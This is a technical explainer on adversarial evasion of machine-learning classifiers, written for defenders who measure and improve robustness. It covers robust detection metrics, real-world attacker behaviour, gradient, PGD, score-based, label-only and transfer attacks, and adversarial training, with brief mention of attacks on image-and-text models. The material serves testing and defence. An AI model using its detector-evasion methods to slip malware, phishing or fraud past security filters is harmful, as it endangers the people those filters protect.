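Suppose a tester gives a detector 1,000 harmful inputs. The detector flags 950 of them before the attack and 600 of those 950 afterwards. The robust detection rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The attack success rate is usually the share of initially flagged inputs that the detector misses after the attack, which is 350 out of 950, or 37%.

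The two rates have different denominators, so they do not add up to 100%. The 50 inputs that the detector missed from the start count against robust detection, since the attacker can send them unchanged, but they are excluded from the attack success rate because they needed no attack.

A second detector with the same false positive rate shows why this matters:

| | First detector | Second detector |
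|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| Still flagged after it | 600 | 600 |
| Robust detection | 60% | 60% |
| Attack success | 37% | 14% |

The second detector had already missed 300 harmful inputs, which is why it appears much more secure when judged only by attack success. The attack success rate is useful for comparing attacks on one detector, but an owner choosing between detectors should look at robust detection.

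Robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs still classified correctly after the attack, can also mislead. Suppose the test set includes 9,000 more inputs, all harmless and unaltered, and the first detector flags 1% of them. It classifies 600 + 8,910 = 9,510 of the 10,000 inputs correctly, so its robust accuracy is 95% even though it misses 40% of attacks.

The measured 60% is an upper limit for these 1,000 inputs, because the tester may have missed some members of A(x) that the detector would pass. The measurement also has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way.

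A single figure also doesn't show how the result depends on the attacker's budget and knowledge. Nasr and colleagues report that changing 13 bytes fooled the original Magika in 90% of cases, while changing even 50 bytes fooled the defended version in only 20%. Some of this difference is a real improvement, but the attacker's knowledge also changed. The first attacker had the exact weights of the deployed model, while the second had to develop the attack on substitute models. In both cases, success meant getting Magika to misidentify the file, which is only one step towards delivering malware.

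### What real attackers do

Many academic threat models assume an attacker who calculates the gradient of the classifier's score. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved such calculations or adversarial examples.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages and passed them to human analysts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give a lower figure of 4,600 uncertain samples for the same study, and say the researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

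This is good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had optimised a page until the detector confidently passed it, no analyst would have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues are also cautious, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

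Attacks on identity checks are also mostly simple. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures and videos of someone else. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded.

One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California using stolen identities, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* (2023). The state approved dozens of them, and the losses came to at least $3.4 million. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* quotes a press report that his fake driving licences showed him in a "cartoonish curly wig".

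Vassilev and colleagues present this as evasion of face recognition, but the face comparison may have worked correctly. According to PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI incidents, ID.me's system matched the man's selfie to the photo on his forged licence, and both showed the same man. These claims would not have violated a requirement that the system never match two different people. The requirement should have been that nobody can get verified under another person's name, which also depends on detecting forged documents and noticing when one face appears on several accounts.

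The case also shows why cost belongs in the threat model. Losses averaged about $19,000 per claim filed, so the fraud would have been profitable even if most attempts had failed.

The best-documented cases from 2025 are demonstrations by researchers, such as the one on Gmail. In another, staff at iProov, a biometrics company, attacked remote identity checks, and the security organisation MITRE published the attack. According to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), they used widely available face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass the checks under a false identity, including a check that a live person was present. Although this happened in a test environment, it matters for the allowed set because the attackers replaced the camera feed itself. A tester who considered only what someone could hold up in front of a camera would have missed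 this attack.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, which white-box evasion requires. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders could submit inputs but not access the model, which is the black-box setting.

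Outsiders could usually submit either very few queries or as many as they liked:

| Queries outsiders can make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few respondents set their limit in that range, but about 24% set a higher one, and an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works within those limits.

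The survey covers AI projects of all kinds, and security classifiers may well differ. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and social media, and a quarter of respondents left at least one of the main access questions unanswered. The figures count only access the owner knows about. Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) said they adapt third-party models, so an attacker may be able to obtain a model closely related to one that is nominally secret.

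### Should the standard be the worst case?

The evidence so far suggests that most attackers have limited knowledge and use methods that need few resources. People disagree about whether a security requirement should therefore assume a weaker attacker.

Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) adds that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so the white-box threat model includes the black-box one. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack therefore withstands every black-box attack too.

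The formula for D leads to the same conclusion. If the classifier flags every member of A(x), the attacker's knowledge makes no difference. Otherwise, it affects only how easily the attacker finds a member that passes. The disagreement is therefore about whether to count failures that exist but are hard to find.

The Gmail study suggests that a model's weights can be easier to find than its owner expects. The production version of Magika had the same weights as the version Google had published, so anyone could have carried out a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues tried keeping the weights secret by retraining the model from a different random start. An attacker who practised on one substitute model and changed ten bytes then succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for one who had the real weights. An attacker with enough data and computing power to train several substitutes got most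 of the way back to the 90% rate.

Critics object that the standard worst-case test often has little to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that most research calls a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs, and says it is unclear how this applies to real deployments.

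Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further, arguing that most defences against gradient-based attacks are expensive and bring little benefit for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally inspect or query. Its claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients comes from earlier work led by Apruzzese, so it is not independent confirmation.

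Much of this criticism is about the allowed set, A(x). Cropping a logo can change many pixels by large amounts, far beyond a small l-infinity limit. A phishing detector could therefore pass a white-box test within that limit and still fail against real attackers. Adding cropping, masking and blurring to A(x) would fix this, but assuming a less knowledgeable attacker would not.

A claim of prediction integrity should therefore assume that the attacker knows a lot about the classifier but can change only what a real attacker could. Weaker threat models are still useful for deciding which problems to fix first, and an owner can reasonably claim resistance to an attacker who has, for example, 100 queries and no access to the weights. But the owner then has to show that the query limit holds and that the weights are secret. Google could not have shown that Magika's weights were secret, because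 it had published them.

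## Searching for inputs that change the prediction

The robust detection rate depends on the worst member of each allowed set. If a spammer may add at most two office words, the toy filter's owner can check every case, because the filter treats all office words alike and the count can only be zero, one or two. If the spammer may add any 30 words from a list of 1,000, there are more than 10^57 combinations, so the owner needs an algorithm that searches for the worst cases without trying them all. Attack algorithms do this, so the owner can use them to estimate the robust detection rate.

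### One step along the gradient

The simplest gradient attack changes every feature once, by the same amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named it the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

The toy filter's gradient, or how fast the score rises with each feature, is simply its list of weights: 2, 3 and −1. Suppose the features are continuous and an attacker may change each one by up to ε. The score falls furthest if the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one:

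x′ = x − ε · sign(w)

Each feature then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight. The sizes add up to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the score falls by 6ε. The prize spam scores 3, which makes ε = 0.5 just enough:

| | Prize words | Links | Office words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Altered | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss L, which grows as the answer gets worse:

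x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

The method finds the worst possible change to the input of a linear classifier, but only approximates it for a neural network, because the network's gradient changes as the input changes.

The direction of a change matters more as the number of features grows. Suppose a linear filter has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each feature by 0.1. The attacker's best direction shifts the score by 10. A random direction typically shifts it by about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel out. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack in testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale in the attacker's best direction raised the error rate to 99%.

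### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
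3. Move each feature by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the new point is outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the best point found.
6. Restart from another random point, as often as the budget permits.

Steps 2 to 4 together give the update rule:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

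With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the prize spam's score falls from 3 to 1.8 and then to 0.6. A third step would move each feature 0.6 from where it started, so the projection pulls it back to 0.5, and the score falls to 0. The result is the same as before because a linear filter's gradient never changes.

The step size has to be small compared with the allowed set but large enough for the search to cross the set in the steps available. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, uses 100 steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. Four steps can reach the edge of the set, and the rest let the search move around within it.

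Restarts help because a search that accepts only lower scores can get stuck. Suppose a non-linear filter gives a spam message a score of 3 with no office words, 2 with one, 4 with two, 1 with three and −1 with four. A search that starts from the original message stops at one office word, because adding another raises the score. A search that starts at three office words continues to four, where the score is low enough for the message to get through.

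Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

Later results suggest that this was a little optimistic. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, found that PGD failed on 1.5% to 3% of images that other attacks could get misclassified. In one example, PGD cut the probability of the correct class to 30%, but the attack failed because the best wrong class reached only 20%. Another attack succeeded despite reaching a lower loss, because it left the correct class at 35% but raised a wrong one to 57%. This can't happen in a filter with only two classes, because lowering one probability raises the other by the same amount.

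### Finding the smallest change that works

PGD searches for the change to the input that most increases the classifier's loss, within a size limit ε set in advance. A minimum-distance attack instead searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction.

For a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips a prediction can be calculated with one division. For the prize spam, the smallest l-infinity change is its score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 3/6 = 0.5. The smallest l2 change is 3/√14, or about 0.80. Neural networks have no such formula, so an attacker has to search. One method in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the permitted distance after each success and expands it after each failure.

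The result is a distance d(x) for each input, which gives robust accuracy at every limit:

robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

If the distances for four spam messages are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 0.3 and 25% at ε = 1. An owner with no good reason to prefer one limit can look at the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Comparing classifiers at a single limit can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 limit, 17 of 20 image classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking.

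An input at the minimum distance barely crosses the threshold, so, as Biggio and colleagues point out, a defender can stop such attacks by adjusting the threshold slightly. If the toy filter's −4 becomes −3.9, the altered message in the table scores 0.1 and the filter flags it. An attack that lowers the score as far as the limit permits better tests whether a small threshold change would help.

### Searching without gradients

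Some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. In other cases, the threat model assumes the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, and the owner wants to know what that attacker could achieve.

In a score-based search, the tester sees the numerical score. Adding one office word to the prize spam lowers its score from 3 to 2, so that word's weight is −1. The tester can work out all the toy filter's weights from three such trials and the original message. Testing each value this way would take too many queries for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, so practical methods estimate the gradient from fewer trials or try random changes and keep the ones that help.

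In a label-only search, the tester learns only whether the filter flagged or passed each input. The search can start from an input that already gets the label the attacker wants, such as the colleague's note, which has no prize words, one link and one office word. If the features are continuous, the tester can change the prize spam gradually into the note. The filter stops flagging the blend 60% of the way to the note, and ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance. The search then takes small random steps towards the original spam and rejects any step that the filter flags.

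In a transfer attack, the tester trains a substitute model on similar data, runs a gradient attack on it and submits the resulting inputs to the real classifier. This works because different models often make the same mistakes, but it usually finds fewer failures than a direct, or white-box, attack. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks but only 46% against white-box attacks.

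| Search | What the attacker sees | Queries to the real classifier per input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | None, if the attacker has a copy |
| Score-based | Numerical scores | Typically under 1,000 |
| Label-only | Final answers | Typically under 1,000 |
| Transfer | Nothing, or answers used to train the substitute | One to submit the result, plus any used for training |

Vassilev and colleagues give the figure of 1,000 for recent black-box methods in general, without separating score-based from label-only search. It is a rough guide, since the number depends on the classifier and how large a change the attacker may make.

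An owner who has the weights can still use gradient-free attacks to check a white-box attack, which should do at least as well as a transfer attack. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a hardened network had a 17.9% error rate under a one-step attack that used its own gradient, and 19.6% when the attack used another network's gradient. The white-box attack had therefore missed some changes that worked.

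### What a result proves

A successful attack disproves a claim of prediction integrity, provided the altered input is in the allowed set. The prize spam with half a link disproves the claim that the toy filter withstands every l-infinity change of 0.5, but it is not evidence about real messages.

A failed attack usually doesn't prove the claim. For most neural networks, the search may have missed an input that works. But checking all three possible counts of office words does settle the question for that allowed set, and the one-step attack settles it for a linear classifier. With ε = 0.4, the prize spam's lowest possible score is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so no l-infinity change of that size can get it past the classifier.

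A tester who runs several attacks should count an input as robust only if all of them fail on it. Liu and colleagues ran PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different objective, on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. PGD succeeded on 56.6% of the images and Carlini-Wagner on 56.3%, but at least one of the two succeeded on 58.1%. That is close to the 58.8% achieved by SDM, the researchers' own newer attack.

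### The 2013 test of PDF malware detectors

An early experiment shows how easily a failed attack can be mistaken for evidence that a classifier is secure. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, and trained detectors on how often about 100 keywords appeared in each file. Removing content can break a PDF, so they let the simulated attacker add up to 50 keywords but remove none. They set each detector's threshold to give 0.5% false positives.

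The linear detectors missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who did not know the weights did almost as well by training a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by the target.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were nearly flat far from the threshold, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, the networks missed many more malicious files. A tester who used only the plain gradient attack would have reported the networks as fairly robust.

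The same change slowed the attack on linear detectors because the search no longer took the most direct route. A change that improves an attack on one classifier can weaken it on another, so it is worth trying more than one attack.

### The same attack in different software

Even a well-chosen attack can give a misleading result if it is poorly implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. Each implementation could use up to 2,000 passes per image, where a pass is one run of the model, either forwards to get an answer or backwards to get a gradient.

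Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because the number of passes per step varies between attacks. A step of the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) takes three passes, for example, while a step of PGD takes two.

AttackBench scores an attack by comparing its robust accuracy curve with the best result any attack achieved on each image. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that finds nothing useful scores 0%.

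The original code for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in one CIFAR-10 test. The version in ART, a widely used software library, scored about 26%. It made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its budget before trying smaller changes. In a test on larger photographs, however, the original code scored 36.2% while another library's version scored 95.9%, apparently because the two used different loss functions.

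These scores depend on default settings and a fixed budget, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the code is wrong. However, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also report programming errors that made attacks crash, and they advise testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

One easy way to test an attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change an image. A working attack should then get every image misclassified, since it can turn one picture into another. One library's version of an attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images.

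AttackBench covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers. Its rankings may not hold for spam or malware classifiers, but the problem of hidden default settings can certainly occur there too.

### Newer comparisons

No single attack is strongest in every setting. Liu and colleagues tested attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier hardened with MART. Under an l-infinity limit, Carlini-Wagner caused 53.7% of images to be misclassified and PGD caused 48.5%. Under an l2 limit, the rates were 48.6% for Carlini-Wagner and 60.4% for PGD. In their figures, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead of SDM at some of the larger sizes of change, although they describe SDM as the strongest attack they tested at every size.

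Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for good combinations of attacks. They started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per pass. This produced sets that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They chose the sets using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others.

The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. At AutoAttack's standard limits, the 12,000-pass sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers for l2 changes, but on only 5 of 13 for l-infinity changes. AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 percentage points for l-infinity changes. The largest gain over AutoAttack was on an l2 test, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. AutoAttack remains a sensible choice for l-infinity tests, but l2 tests benefit from other attacks.

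### Choosing attacks for a threat model and a budget

The search starts with defining the set of allowed changes, because an attack that makes the wrong kind of change measures the wrong property. The next table lists starting points for common threat models.

| Threat model | Attacks to run |
|---|---|
| Knows the weights, can change each feature slightly | Two gradient attacks with different loss functions, several restarts, one minimum-distance attack and one attack without gradients |
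| Knows the weights, can make only certain edits | Every permitted combination if there are few enough; otherwise a search that tries the most promising edits first |
| Has 1,000 queries and sees scores | Score-based search with 1,000 queries per input, and transfer |
| Has 100 queries and sees only answers | Label-only search with 100 queries per input, and transfer |
| Cannot query the classifier | Transfer from several different substitute models |

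The tester can use the gradient to choose which permitted edit to try next, but should score the actual edited object. The toy filter's gradient points to removing the link, which would ruin the advert, so the tester has to choose among office words.

A query limit does not restrict what an attacker does with a substitute model, so transfer appears in every black-box row. The 100 labelled files in the PDF experiment would fit within the smaller limit.

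The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs times the passes per input. Testing 1,000 inputs with 4,000 passes each takes 4 million passes, or about 33 minutes on a machine that does 2,000 per second. Starting with the attack that needs the least computation saves time, since the tester can leave the inputs it succeeds on out of later attacks.

If the full test still takes too much computation, using fewer inputs is safer than using weaker attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a test that did both, using a quarter of the test images and 40 steps instead of 100. A random quarter of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images gives a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. Cutting the number of steps can only make the classifier look more robust, and a tester can't know by how much without running the longer test. The paper argues that weak inputs fail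 early and strong ones rarely fail later. But Liu and colleagues found that Auto-PGD's results levelled off only after about 500 steps in total, so a tester should check the paper's claim on a small sample first.

The same check shows when to stop. For the 13 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues held back, tripling the search from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points at the standard l-infinity limits. For l1 changes, where the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, it fell by up to 3.2 points. An owner comparing two classifiers can sometimes stop sooner. If a new classifier has lower robust accuracy after 4,000 passes than the current one has after 12,000, searching the new one further can only widen the gap.

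## Training the classifier to resist altered inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against evasion. The classifier's owner searches for altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest robust risk, which counts only the worst allowed version of each example:

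min over w of E [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_w(x′), y) ]

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. A single training step works on both:

1. Take a training example x with its true class y.
2. Search the allowed set A(x) for the version x′ with the highest loss under the current weights.
3. Calculate how the loss at x′ changes with each weight.
4. Move each weight a little in the direction that lowers this loss.

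The search has to start again at every step, because an input that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Suppose the spammer may add up to three office words. The worst version of the prize spam contains all three and scores 0. A common loss for a spam message is max(0, 1 − score), which is 1 here and falls to 0 once the score reaches 1. To reduce the loss, training multiplies each feature's count by a learning rate of 0.1 and adds the result to that feature's weight. The message has two prize words, one link and three office words, so their weights rise from 2, 3 and −1 to 2.2, 3.1 and −0.7. The constant rises from −4 to −3.9.

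| Message | Prize words | Links | Office words | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize spam | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Prize spam with three office words | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Colleague's note | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Office raffle notice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The filter now catches the disguised spam, but it also flags a harmless office raffle notice that used to pass. This happens because the filter relies less on office words, which are evidence of legitimate mail. Further training steps on harmless messages would move some of the weights back toward their earlier values.

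For a neural network, the search in step 2 usually uses projected gradient descent, and each update averages over a batch of examples. The search may miss the worst input, and the network then trains on an easier problem than the formula describes. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee robustness, even on the training examples.

### Choosing the settings

The size of the allowed set strongly affects accuracy on both altered and unaltered inputs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 under several l-infinity limits and tested each version at its own limit. With the paper's own training method, robust accuracy was 76% at a limit of 2/255, 62% at 4/255 and 26% at 16/255. Accuracy on unaltered images at the same three limits was 89%, 86% and 58%.

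If the classifier does poorly on ordinary inputs, the set of edits used in training may be too large. Some of the edits may even change an input's true class, so the classifier learns wrong answers. A set that is too small is harder to notice, because the classifier does well in any test that uses the same set. To detect this, the owner has to test the classifier on edits from outside the set.

Training time depends mostly on the number of attack steps. Each step takes as much computation as a weight update, so training with a ten-step attack takes about 11 times as long as ordinary training. Training with a one-step attack is much faster but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand that attack but not a longer search. In the same 2025 experiments, a network trained with the plain fast gradient sign method at 16/255 classified 75% of unaltered images correctly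 and 0% under AutoAttack. Adding random noise to the training images before the attack raised robust accuracy to 22.5%.

A weak test can miss a milder version of the same problem. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that its largest network scored 52.2% under ten steps of PGD, slightly above a medium-sized network's 51.5%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the largest network scored only 43.8%. Retraining it with a two-step attack raised that score to 47.6%.

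Training for too long can also reduce robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows robust accuracy on test images peaking just after the 100th epoch (pass through the training data), when the learning rate first drops, and then falling as training continues. An owner can catch this by attacking a separate set of validation examples during training, and then keep the weights that did best on them.

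More training data can reduce this kind of overfitting, in which a classifier resists attacks on its training examples but not on new ones. The extra examples can be synthetic, meaning another model generated them. Their quality matters as well as their number. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, one network design reached 63.4% accuracy under these attacks with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 and 67.3% with 20 million from a better generator in 2023. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the generator may not explain the whole gain.

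If robust accuracy is low even on the training examples, the network may be too small. The leaderboard has four entries from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that used a million synthetic images each, which makes it easier to see the effect of size:

| Network, smallest to largest | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.7% | 83.5% |
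| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.7% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 88.5% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.6% | 88.5% |

The first two increases in size each added about four points of robust accuracy, but the last added less than half a point. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to the architecture, especially to the layers that first process the image, also significantly affected robustness.

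### Current robust accuracy

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher top score of 75.28% for a modified version of the same model, but that score is under AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the modified version second.

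*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. This is well above the best leaderboard score listed by Bunzel, 62.12%, if both results use the same limit of 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet. Wu and colleagues attribute their result largely to synthetic data and larger models. They also had to control oscillations in the training loss, which led to overfitting.

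Older scores show how far the field has come. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.61% on ImageNet as a new record.

| Data set | Model | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, as published in 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Current leader | 73.7% | 93.7% |
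| ImageNet | *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 38.6% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | Leaderboard's best, 2024 | 62.1% | 78.8% |

Even the leading model on CIFAR-10 gets more than a quarter of the images wrong when an attacker may change each colour value by about 3% of its range. Larger models and more data may not close the gap completely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 study behind the leading model found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. Those images arguably don't belong in the set an attacker is allowed to use.

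### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so readers can't easily see how much accuracy on unaltered images was lost in making them robust. Bunzel compared this accuracy for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with that of ordinary models. For 90 of them, published figures were available for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. The next table gives the average differences in percentage points.

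| Data set and limit | Same-architecture pairs | Difference from same architecture | Difference of all robust models from best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The same-architecture column gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the best ordinary models often use stronger designs. An eight-point loss can be serious, since a classifier whose accuracy falls from 96% to 88% makes three times as many errors.

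These averages include many old models, and newer ones lose less ordinary accuracy. Average ordinary accuracy among robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% ordinary accuracy.

The estimated loss of accuracy on unaltered images also depends on the baseline, since Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources and didn't retrain the models. The network that reached 67.3% with 20 million synthetic images scores 92.4% on unaltered images. That is 3.6 points below Bunzel's baseline for the architecture, 96.0%, but 2.3 points below RobustBench's own ordinary model with the same architecture, which scores 94.8%. Neither comparison shows how an ordinary model would have done with the same synthetic images.

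None of these figures separate false negatives from false positives, so the owner of a security filter should measure both on unaltered inputs before and after adversarial training.

### More data without adversarial training

Collecting more ordinary data would be simpler than attacking the classifier throughout training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether more data makes classifiers resist altered inputs, using 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate on test images altered with colour changes, geometric masks, added objects, common kinds of image damage and changes of artistic style.

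A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in attack success, but models trained on more data also tend to be larger. With the two effects separated, ten times more data lowered attack success by only 0.46 points, while ten times more parameters lowered it by 12.5 points. Going from the smallest data set to the largest, an 18,000-fold increase, would therefore lower attack success by about 2 points, rather than the roughly 13 points implied by the first estimate.

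The quality of the training data may explain some of the remaining differences. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well.

These tests provide reasonable evidence about awkward or unusual images but weak evidence about a determined attacker, because none of them used gradients to search for the worst alteration of each image.

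### More computation at detection time

Some models can use more computation on each input by reasoning in text before they answer. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps image-and-text models resist altered images. They gave each model 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool a set of substitute models, and asked it to choose from 30 labels.

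LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, improved from 38% to 44.5% when it reasoned first. A version with a lightly hardened image encoder improved from 56% to 65.5%, and a version with much more adversarial training improved from 62% to 73%. Only the two hardened models' gains were statistically significant at the chosen level. With 200 images, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is not very convincing by itself. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points in a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels, which gives the pattern some support.

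The difference was clearer in white-box attacks, where the extra computation came from repeating an instruction to trust a written description over the image. With five repetitions, the attack on the most hardened model needed an average of 63 steps, up from 25. For the model without adversarial training, the average rose only from 6 to 7. These attacks used a very large perturbation limit of 64/255. At 16/255, the lightly hardened model also benefited, with the average rising from 19 steps to 27.

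Extra computation therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it. Its benefit is also limited because an attacker with the weights can easily run 63 steps. McDonald and colleagues mention other research in which longer reasoning increased risk when attackers could see the reasoning or the model could act on its own.

### Hardening malware detectors

Results on images don't show how well adversarial training works when attackers must produce working software. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested seven Android malware detectors with three ways of turning apps into features. Their data set contained 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware.

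The simulated attacker, like the one in Pierazzi and colleagues' experiment, could add fragments of code from harmless apps. A program learned by trial and error which fragment to add next and when to submit the result. It trained on a substitute detector, where it received a large reward for each evasion and lost a point for each added fragment or rejected submission. It then attacked the real detector, which returned only "harmful" or "harmless".

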